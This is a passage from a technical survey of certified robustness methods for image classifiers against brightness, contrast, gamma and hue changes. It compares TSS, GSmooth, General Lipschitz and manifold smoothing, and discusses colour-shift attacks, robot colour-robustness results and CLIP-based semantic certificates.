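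Another part of TSS, its method for rotation, looks more suitable. Rotation isn't resolvable either, because every rotation blends neighbouring pixels. For such changes, Li and colleagues add ordinary noise to the pixels, which certifies an L2 ball around an image. They do this for many rotated versions of the image and prove that the balls cover all the rotations in between. They note that this works for any transformation in which pixel values change continuously with the parameter, and clipped brightness is one.

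A rough calculation suggests that the amount of computation would be acceptable. For scaling on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used a pixel noise level of 0.12, and the smoothed classifier kept 79.8% accuracy on unaltered images. With a winning probability of 0.9, the L2 radius is 0.12 × 1.28 = 0.154. A brightness shift of t moves a CIFAR-10 photograph by at most t·√3072, or 55.4t, even with clipping. Each vote therefore covers shifts up to 0.0028 in either direction, and about 145 votes cover the range from −0.4 to 0.4. By comparison, Li and colleagues used 556 angles for rotation. Full-sized photographs would be harder, because the pixel noise used for rotation on ImageNet lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 46.2%.

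### Gamma correction and rounding

Gamma correction, x^g, avoids clipping, but its exponents multiply instead of adding. Taking logarithms would turn the products into sums and allow normal noise, as for brightness. Muravev and Petiushko instead draw the exponent from a Rayleigh distribution, which is lopsided and produces only positive numbers. They scale it so that half the draws fall below 1, the exponent that leaves the image unchanged.

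The worst case is again a network that is right up to some limit and wrong beyond it. The certificate covers the exponents g with

√(ln p / ln ½) < g < √(ln(1 − p) / ln ½).

For p = 0.9, g can lie between 0.39 and 1.82, the exponents below which 10% and 90% of the random draws fall. A pixel at 0.5 can then become as light as 0.76 or as dark as 0.28. With normal noise on the logarithm, a lower limit of 0.39 would come with an upper limit of 1/0.39, or 2.56, so the Rayleigh certificate covers more lightening than darkening. On CIFAR-10, Rayleigh noise gave higher certified accuracy than normal, Laplace or uniform noise for small exponents, but not for all exponents.

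Because rounding to 8 bits breaks the multiplication rule, Muravev and Petiushko repair the proof with a second vote inside the first. For each random exponent, they classify many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added to the pixels at a level of 0.25. This inner vote tolerates small L2 errors, including most rounding errors. The number of classifier runs is the product of the two sample sizes, so they had to use far fewer random exponents.

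The repair also raises the majority needed for certification. The limits on the rounding error, measured on training images, hold in only 90% of cases. The other 10% count as possible wrong votes, as does a further 1% for measurement uncertainty. To certify exponents from 0.71 to 1.33, the winning class therefore needs about 82% of the outer vote instead of 71%. The guarantee also assumes that new photographs have rounding errors like those in the training set. Muravev and Petiushko describe a stricter version that would calculate the error separately for each photograph.

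### Methods for more kinds of change

TSS needs a new derivation for each combination of changes, and two later methods try to avoid this. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second neural network to imitate the transformation. One part encodes the strength of the change, another encodes the picture, and a third turns the sum of the two codes into the changed image. Adding random noise to this sum makes up for the lack of a rule for combining changes. Because the imitation is imperfect, the method reduces the certified range from R to R (1 − Aε), where ε is an upper bound on the difference between the imitated and the real image and A is a constant that doesn't depend on the classifier. The certificate is sound only if this bound holds for every strength in the range.

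GSmooth certified changes for which TSS has no proof, such as pixelation, with a certified accuracy of 45.3% on CIFAR-10. It improved little on TSS for colour changes. For brightness and contrast changes of up to 40%, Hao and colleagues report 82.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.4% for TSS. They expected similar results because the two methods work similarly when a transformation is resolvable.

In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) still require a transformation to be resolvable but replace the separate derivations with a numerical procedure. It computes how fast the winning probability can fall, for the worst possible network, as the parameters move away from "no change". Adding up these rates along a path shows whether the class could lose its majority before the end. If it could not, that one check certifies every setting on the path. For brightness alone, the calculation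 reproduces σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

They compared certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 random copies for each. A dash marks changes for which they list no result.

| Change | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth | Muravev and Petiushko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% | 68% | 67% | – |
| Contrast factor | 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | – | 67% | 68% |
| Brightness and contrast | as above | 62% | 59% | 62% | – |
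| Gamma exponent | 0.5 to 1 | 66% | – | – | 61% |
| Gamma exponent | 1 to 2 | 66% | – | – | 54% |

One percentage point is five photographs, so the first two rows show no real difference. The gain for gamma exponents above 1 is much larger. Korzh and colleagues also certified gamma correction and contrast together, which is possible because changes of the form e^k x^g combine into changes of the same form. With exponents from 0.8 to 1.4 and contrast factors from 0.6 to 2, certified accuracy was 62%. Additive brightness wouldn't fit, because changes of the form (x + b)^g don't combine into an equally simple form.

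Unlike TSS's formulas, the numerical procedure estimates the worst-case rates from random samples and interpolates between grid points, and both steps introduce errors. Korzh and colleagues found that larger samples and finer grids hardly changed the results, which is reassuring but doesn't make the estimates proven limits. The method also can't handle clipped brightness, which isn't resolvable.

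### Noise shaped by similar photographs

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) fit the noise to each photograph instead of choosing a transformation in advance. Their method finds the 500 most similar images in a collection, measures how they differ from one another, and adds noise mainly in the directions in which they vary most. The certified set is an ellipsoid, long in those directions and narrow in all others.

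For a network that detects smiles in photographs of faces, the new method's certified accuracy at a noise setting of 0.5 was 92%, compared with 45% for equal noise on every pixel. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the setting is the actual noise level for equal pixel noise, but in the new method it multiplies the variation among similar photographs. The two certified sets therefore differ in size as well as shape. The test was also small, with 100 photographs and 100 random copies of each.

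The ellipsoid is unlikely to contain an exact change of brightness. Differences among 500 images span fewer than 500 directions, while a photograph has many thousands of values, and adding the same number to every value would have to be an exact combination of those directions. Some of them may resemble a change of brightness, since lighting probably varies among similar photographs. A large hue shift fits even less well, because the image follows a curved path as its hue changes.

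The guarantee also assumes that the program keeps using the noise it calculated for the original photograph. A deployed system receives only the changed photograph, so it may find different neighbours and calculate different noise. Niazi and colleagues state that they hold the noise fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover a system that recalculates it.

### Hue, saturation and lightness

None of these five methods certifies against changes of hue, saturation or lightness. The omission of hue is surprising, because hue suits the theory better than brightness does. Two hue shifts in a row add up exactly, grey pixels stay grey, and no value leaves the range from 0 to 1. The brightness formula therefore applies unchanged, apart from rounding. With a noise level of 1 (60 degrees) and a winning probability of 0.9, it would certify hue shifts up to 1.28 (77 degrees).

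Because hue is circular, a vote could draw the hue shift evenly from the whole colour wheel. Shifting the photograph's hue beforehand would then leave the distribution of random copies unchanged, so the winning probability would stay the same. Any class with a clear majority would be certified for every hue. But the network would have to recognise the object in all colours, which would lower its accuracy wherever colour distinguishes the classes.

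Saturation and lightness in HSL are harder to certify because both stop at 0 and 1, and a pixel that reaches either limit loses information, just as it does when it clips. Blending an image with its greyscale copy also changes saturation, but it leaves the greyscale copy practically unchanged, so two successive blending factors multiply, as gamma exponents do. Factors between 0 and 1 never cause clipping, so a vote could certify reductions of saturation defined in this way.

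TSS's method for rotation can still be used for the HSL versions, because the pixel values of a fixed photograph change continuously with saturation and lightness. A saturation change of t moves a pixel value by at most t/2, and a lightness change of t moves it by at most 2t. With the same pixel noise and majority as in the calculation for clipped brightness, certifying a range from −0.4 to 0.4 on a CIFAR-10 photograph would take at most 73 votes for saturation and 289 for lightness. Li and colleagues report no such test.

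## What the certified set contains and leaves out

A certificate for hue shifts of up to 60 degrees proves that the classifier's prediction stays the same under every such shift. This is useful in practice only if the correct label also stays the same, and if real lamps, weather and cameras change images the way the hue-shift formula does.

### Whether the object survives

In 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran tested how badly colour changes alone can mislead a classifier. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* describes an attack that converts a CIFAR-10 photograph to HSV, adds one random number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and leaves the value unchanged. The attack tries up to 1,000 settings per photograph and stops at the first misclassification. The hue shift can be up to a full turn. The saturation shift starts at zero, and its range widens by 0.001 in each direction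 with every trial, so the attack tries weak changes of saturation before strong ones.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network trained against L-infinity attacks | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, also trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first trial, a hue shift alone, fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of the photographs. A successful attack rules out a certificate, so the network's certified accuracy over the same range of hue and saturation can't exceed 5.7%.

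Hosseini and Poovendran count every changed answer as an error because they consider the object still recognisable. They argue that people name objects by shape more than by colour, which psychologists call shape bias, but they report no test in which people labelled the altered pictures. They also treat the HSV value as the part of the image that holds the object's structure, which isn't always true. Pure red and white both have a value of 1, so removing all the saturation from a flat red disc on a white background makes the disc disappear.

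Increasing brightness can also erase objects, because pixel values are clipped at 1. At b = 0.4, every pixel value of 0.6 or more becomes 1. A photograph of a white ship in fog and one of a white bird against snow would turn into the same white square if neither contained a value below 0.6. If a classifier were certified on both photographs over a range that includes b = 0.4, it would have to give the ship and the bird the same label.

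### When colour is the answer

For some tasks, a hue certificate would prove that the classifier makes a mistake. Suppose a classifier sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe. A shift of 120 degrees turns a red tomato green, so a certificate for that shift on a ripe tomato proves that the classifier also calls the green version ripe. With traffic lights, both the position and the colour of the lit lamp show the signal, but a classifier that sees only a close-up of the lamp can use only the colour.

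If a classifier tells objects apart by colour, the difference in hue between them limits the range of hue shifts that can be certified. Suppose two photographs of a ball on a grey table are identical except that one ball is pure red and the other pure green. Shifting the hue of the first by 60 degrees and the second by −60 degrees gives the same picture, with a yellow ball. If a classifier gives the two original photographs different labels, no correct proof can cover shifts of 60 degrees in both directions on both photographs, because the picture of the yellow ball would need both labels.

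Much larger hue shifts are acceptable for road signs, because shape and symbols usually identify a German road sign without its colour. Mohapatra and colleagues certified an average hue range of 139 degrees on their road-sign network.

Keeping the hue fixed doesn't remove the problem entirely. Pink and red can have the same hue, and lowering the HSL lightness of the pink (1, 0.6, 0.6) by 0.3 gives pure red.

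### Robots that lost their sense of colour

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found that training a model for robustness to light can destroy its ability to use colour. They studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In their main test, a robot arm had to pick up either a red ball or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed.

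They trained three versions of one such model, SmolVLA. The first was trained only on unaltered images. The second was trained on images with random changes of every kind, including any hue shift, saturation factors from 0 to 4 and brightness factors from 0.2 to 3. The third, which they call ChromaGuard, used the same changes but kept the hue fixed. Each version then made 80 attempts under ordinary light and 80 under a coloured spotlight.

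| Training images | Success, ordinary light | Success, spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| All changes except hue | 95.0% | 88.8% |

Under ordinary light, the version trained on hue shifts succeeded 39 times and grasped the wrong ball 37 times, roughly what random choice would produce. The version trained on unaltered images grasped the wrong ball twice, and ChromaGuard never did.

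A simulated test with greyscale images suggests why. When Watanabe and colleagues removed the colour from benchmark tasks, the success rate of the version trained on unaltered images fell from 89.4% to 10.0%. The version trained on hue shifts scored 89.8% in colour and 90.5% in grey. It had apparently stopped using colour, which didn't lower its score because the colour of an object seldom matters in these tasks.

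The remedy was less convincing in other tests. When the robot had to tell red from pink, ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of 40 attempts under ordinary light and 72.5% under the spotlight, and every failure under the spotlight involved a ball of the wrong colour. On a second model, π0.5, fixing the hue gave a success rate of 51.3% under ordinary light, compared with 47.5% for training on unaltered images, a difference well within the margin of error. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5 did not learn to distinguish colours well in its original training.

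Training a classifier to be certifiable over all hues would also favour ignoring colour, although the study itself involves no certificates. Where colour matters, a safer target is a range of brightness, contrast and moderate saturation with the hue held fixed.

### Light that varies across the image

Changes of brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness each apply one rule to the whole image, so two pixels with the same colour still match afterwards. A shadow across half of an evenly grey road darkens only that half, so no certificate for these changes covers the resulting image, however wide its range. The bias fields from an earlier section allow the light to vary gradually across the image, but smooth patterns can't reproduce the sharp edge of a shadow.

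The five changes can't reproduce the tint that coloured light gives to grey surfaces, because they all keep grey pixels grey, except in software that treats grey as a faded red. *CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark for combined attacks, cites a camera lens filter as a real-life cause of changes in hue and saturation. But suppose an amber filter lets through all of the red light, 80% of the green and half of the blue. If pixel values were proportional to light, the grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would become (0.5, 0.4, 0.25), which no hue shift can produce. The evening sun and coloured lamps also tint grey surfaces, as does a camera's white balance, which scales the three channels separately. Such tints would be easy to certify with the methods already described, because a separate factor for each channel gives a linear perturbation layer with three inputs.

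*CARBEN* also links brightness attacks to a camera's aperture. Opening the aperture multiplies the light at every point of the sensor. Image files usually store roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so doubling the light multiplies each stored value by about 1.37. This operation, called contrast in earlier sections, keeps black pixels black, whereas adding b makes them lighter.

In simulation, Watanabe and colleagues lit the robot's workspace unevenly, using spotlights of random colour, intensity, height and width. On one set of tasks, the success rate fell from 81.2% to 15.4%, and a search over 300 spotlight settings found one that reduced it to zero. The version trained on colour changes of the whole image still succeeded in 77.4% of attempts under random spotlights. Training on uniform changes can therefore help against uneven light, but a certificate for uniform changes doesn't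 cover it.

### Recolouring attacks

The colour attack of Laidlaw and Feizi recolours the whole photograph with one function, which moves a grid of points in the colour space. In the RGB version, the grid has 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 points, and each can move by up to 0.1 per channel. The attack adjusts these movements to increase the classifier's error, with a penalty when neighbouring points move differently.

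A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 1,024 pixels, so if their colours are far enough apart, the attack can change each one almost independently, even though it applies a single function to the whole image. Only the penalty discourages this. The possible changes then resemble an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 more than a brightness shift.

The attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 5.9%. A version that works in CIELUV, a colour space related to Lab, lowered it to 3.0%. Accuracy under attack was still only 4.1% when every image was converted to greyscale before classification. A network trained against the CIELUV version kept 45.8% accuracy.

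A brightness certificate doesn't cover these pictures, even if it allows larger changes. Suppose the function sends the greys 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The middle value falls by 0.1 while the other two rise by 0.1, but a brightness change would shift all three by the same amount. A certificate that also covers contrast still leaves these pictures out, because a contrast change would scale both gaps between neighbouring greys by the same factor. Here the first gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 and the second grows from 0.3 to 0.5.

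ColorFool, Shamsabadi's attack, can also change the same colour differently in different parts of a photograph. A segmentation network first divides the photograph into regions such as people, sky and walls. The attack leaves people unchanged and shifts the colours of plants, water and sky only within natural-looking ranges. Every other region gets its own random shift in the a and b coordinates of Lab, while the lightness stays fixed. A wall and a curtain that started out the same colour can therefore end up different colours, which can't happen when a single function of colour is applied to the whole image.

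On ImageNet, ColorFool changed the predictions of three networks for 92% to 99.5% of the photographs. A verifier would need two parameters per region to cover the color changes ColorFool can make. Ten regions would require 20 parameters, and halving each parameter's range once would split the set into about a million parts.

The evidence that the pictures still look natural is an automatic quality score, not human ratings. In attacks on one ImageNet network, ColorFool's pictures scored 5.24 on average, the originals 5.23 and the HSV-shifted pictures 4.80. On photographs of places, the recoloured versions scored 5.22 and the originals 5.02, so the score may reflect how attractive the colours are more than how realistic they are.

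### Simulated weather, blur and noise

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain standard test photographs with computer-generated damage such as fog, blur and noise. Li and colleagues used them to test whether TSS networks cope with changes outside the certified set. They applied 19 kinds of corruption at the highest of five severity levels, with 500 photographs for each. The TSS networks were trained for a combination of blur, translation, brightness and contrast. AugMix, the main competing method, trains a network on mixtures of randomly altered copies and provides no certificate.

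| Corruption | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, AugMix | CIFAR-10, TSS | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, AugMix | ImageNet, TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 | 53.9% | 65.6% | 67.4% | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| Brightness | 82.4% | 82.4% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 35.8% |
| Saturation | 79.6% | 83.4% | 63.6% | 41.6% | 43.4% | 25.8% |
| Contrast | 23.8% | 26.0% | 49.8% | 4.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |
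| Gaussian blur | 34.6% | 67.4% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 15.2% | 33.0% |
| Pixelation | 42.0% | 59.0% | 76.0% | 19.6% | 39.2% | 55.6% |

On average, TSS is slightly ahead of AugMix on CIFAR-10 and about four points behind on ImageNet. Its largest gains are on blur, noise and pixelation. On brightness, one of the changes it was trained for, TSS scores 11 points below an undefended network on CIFAR-10 and 21 points below on ImageNet.

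Li and colleagues suspect that the corruption is too severe, since they found some of the brightness and contrast images hard to recognise themselves. Severity can't be the whole explanation, because the undefended network classified 82.4% of the brightened CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training for four changes at once probably lowered accuracy in general. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored only 67.6% under random attacks within the certified range of those changes.

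None of this contradicts the certificates, which covered brightness and contrast changes of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ImageNet, without clipping. The strongest corruptions are probably well outside those limits.

Robustness carried over much better when Li and colleagues kept the same formula and only widened the range. Widening the brightness range on ImageNet from 40% to 50% lowered certified accuracy from 70.0% to 69.6%. For contrast combined with a 40% brightness change, widening the contrast range from 40% to 50% lowered certified accuracy much further, from 61.4% to 45.0%, although accuracy under attack barely changed.

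AugMix shows that a model can do well on corrupted images and still have little or no certified accuracy. When Li and colleagues applied the same voting procedure to it, its certified accuracy for the four combined changes was 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, compared with 58.2% and 32.8% for TSS.

### Two changes at once

Certifying each change separately doesn't certify their combination. Suppose one certificate covers brightness changes b from −0.2 to 0.2 with the contrast unchanged, and another covers contrast changes c from −0.2 to 0.2 with the brightness unchanged. On a graph with b and c as its axes, the two certificates cover only a cross inside the square where both b and c lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If the margin is 1 − 4|b| − 4|c|, it is at least 0.2 everywhere on the cross but −0.6 at the corners of the square.

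*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) measures how accuracy falls as an attacker combines more changes. The attack searches for the most harmful strength of each change and the most harmful order in which to apply them. The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

| Changes the attack can use | Ordinary training | Training against combined attacks |
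|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| The same plus rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| The same plus brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
| The same plus contrast | 21.1% | 38.9% |

Training against L-infinity attacks made matters worse, with only 9.0% accuracy against all five changes.

Some of the drop at each step may come from the added change alone, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of combining changes. The effect of order is clearer evidence that the combination matters. Using the same five changes and ranges on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Hsiung and colleagues measured 59.7% accuracy when the order was random and 44.2% when the attack chose it.

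In the TSS formulas, changing brightness before contrast gives a different picture from changing contrast before brightness, so a certificate for one order may not cover the other.

A combination of changes needs its own proof, and Korzh and colleagues designed their method to provide one. Adding a second change may reduce certified accuracy only slightly. Li and colleagues certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10 degrees, and 70.2% when they also allowed brightness changes of up to 10%.

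### Changes described in words

In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) describe a change with text instead of a formula. They tested CLIP, a model that turns both images and captions into vectors of length 1. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a gyoza" and picks the caption whose vector points in the most similar direction.

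The user specifies a change by writing two captions that differ in one attribute, such as "a photo of a flower" and "a photo of a red flower". The vectors of these captions define a plane. The method splits the image's vector into a part inside the plane and a remainder, rotates the part inside the plane towards the second caption, and keeps the remainder fixed. At angle φ, the margin between two classes is

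A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are constants computed from the vectors. Setting this to zero gives every angle at which the answer can change, so the method needs no bound propagation. For a margin of 0.03 cos φ − 0.04 sin φ + 0.01, for example, the answer holds up to 48 degrees. In one real example, CLIP's answer for a photograph of a gyoza stayed the same over the first 77% of the path towards "triangular gyoza" and then became "samosa".

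The guarantee assumes that similarity to a caption measures how strongly an image shows the attribute. To account for possible disagreement between images and text, Yang and colleagues also assume that the vectors of an image and its matching caption are at most δ apart, and require the margin to exceed δ times the distance between the vectors of the two class captions. If that distance is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, the range in the example shrinks from 48 to 19 degrees.

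The experiments use a chosen value of δ rather than a measured one. At δ = 1 no certificate is possible, because the margin can't exceed the distance between the class captions. An image and a caption with a cosine similarity of 0.5 (where 1 means the same direction) are already a distance of 1 apart. Matching pairs in CLIP usually have a lower similarity, so they are even farther apart.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the rotation follows real changes by comparing it with paths fitted to series of real photographs. They measured the share of each path over which the answer stayed the same. For colour, the average difference between the two shares ranged from 0 to 21 percentage points across collections, and was smaller than the difference for a straight line between two images. But the comparison is partly circular, because CLIP itself ordered the photographs.

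With an explicit formula, anyone can compute the picture at b = 0.2 and check whether a given file belongs to the certified set. But an angle of 20 degrees between two captions doesn't define a picture, and there may be no picture with the corresponding vector. CLIP's image encoder, which turns pixels into a vector, runs only once, on the original photograph. If it encodes a darker version poorly, that version's vector can be far from the certified path, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their certificates as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.
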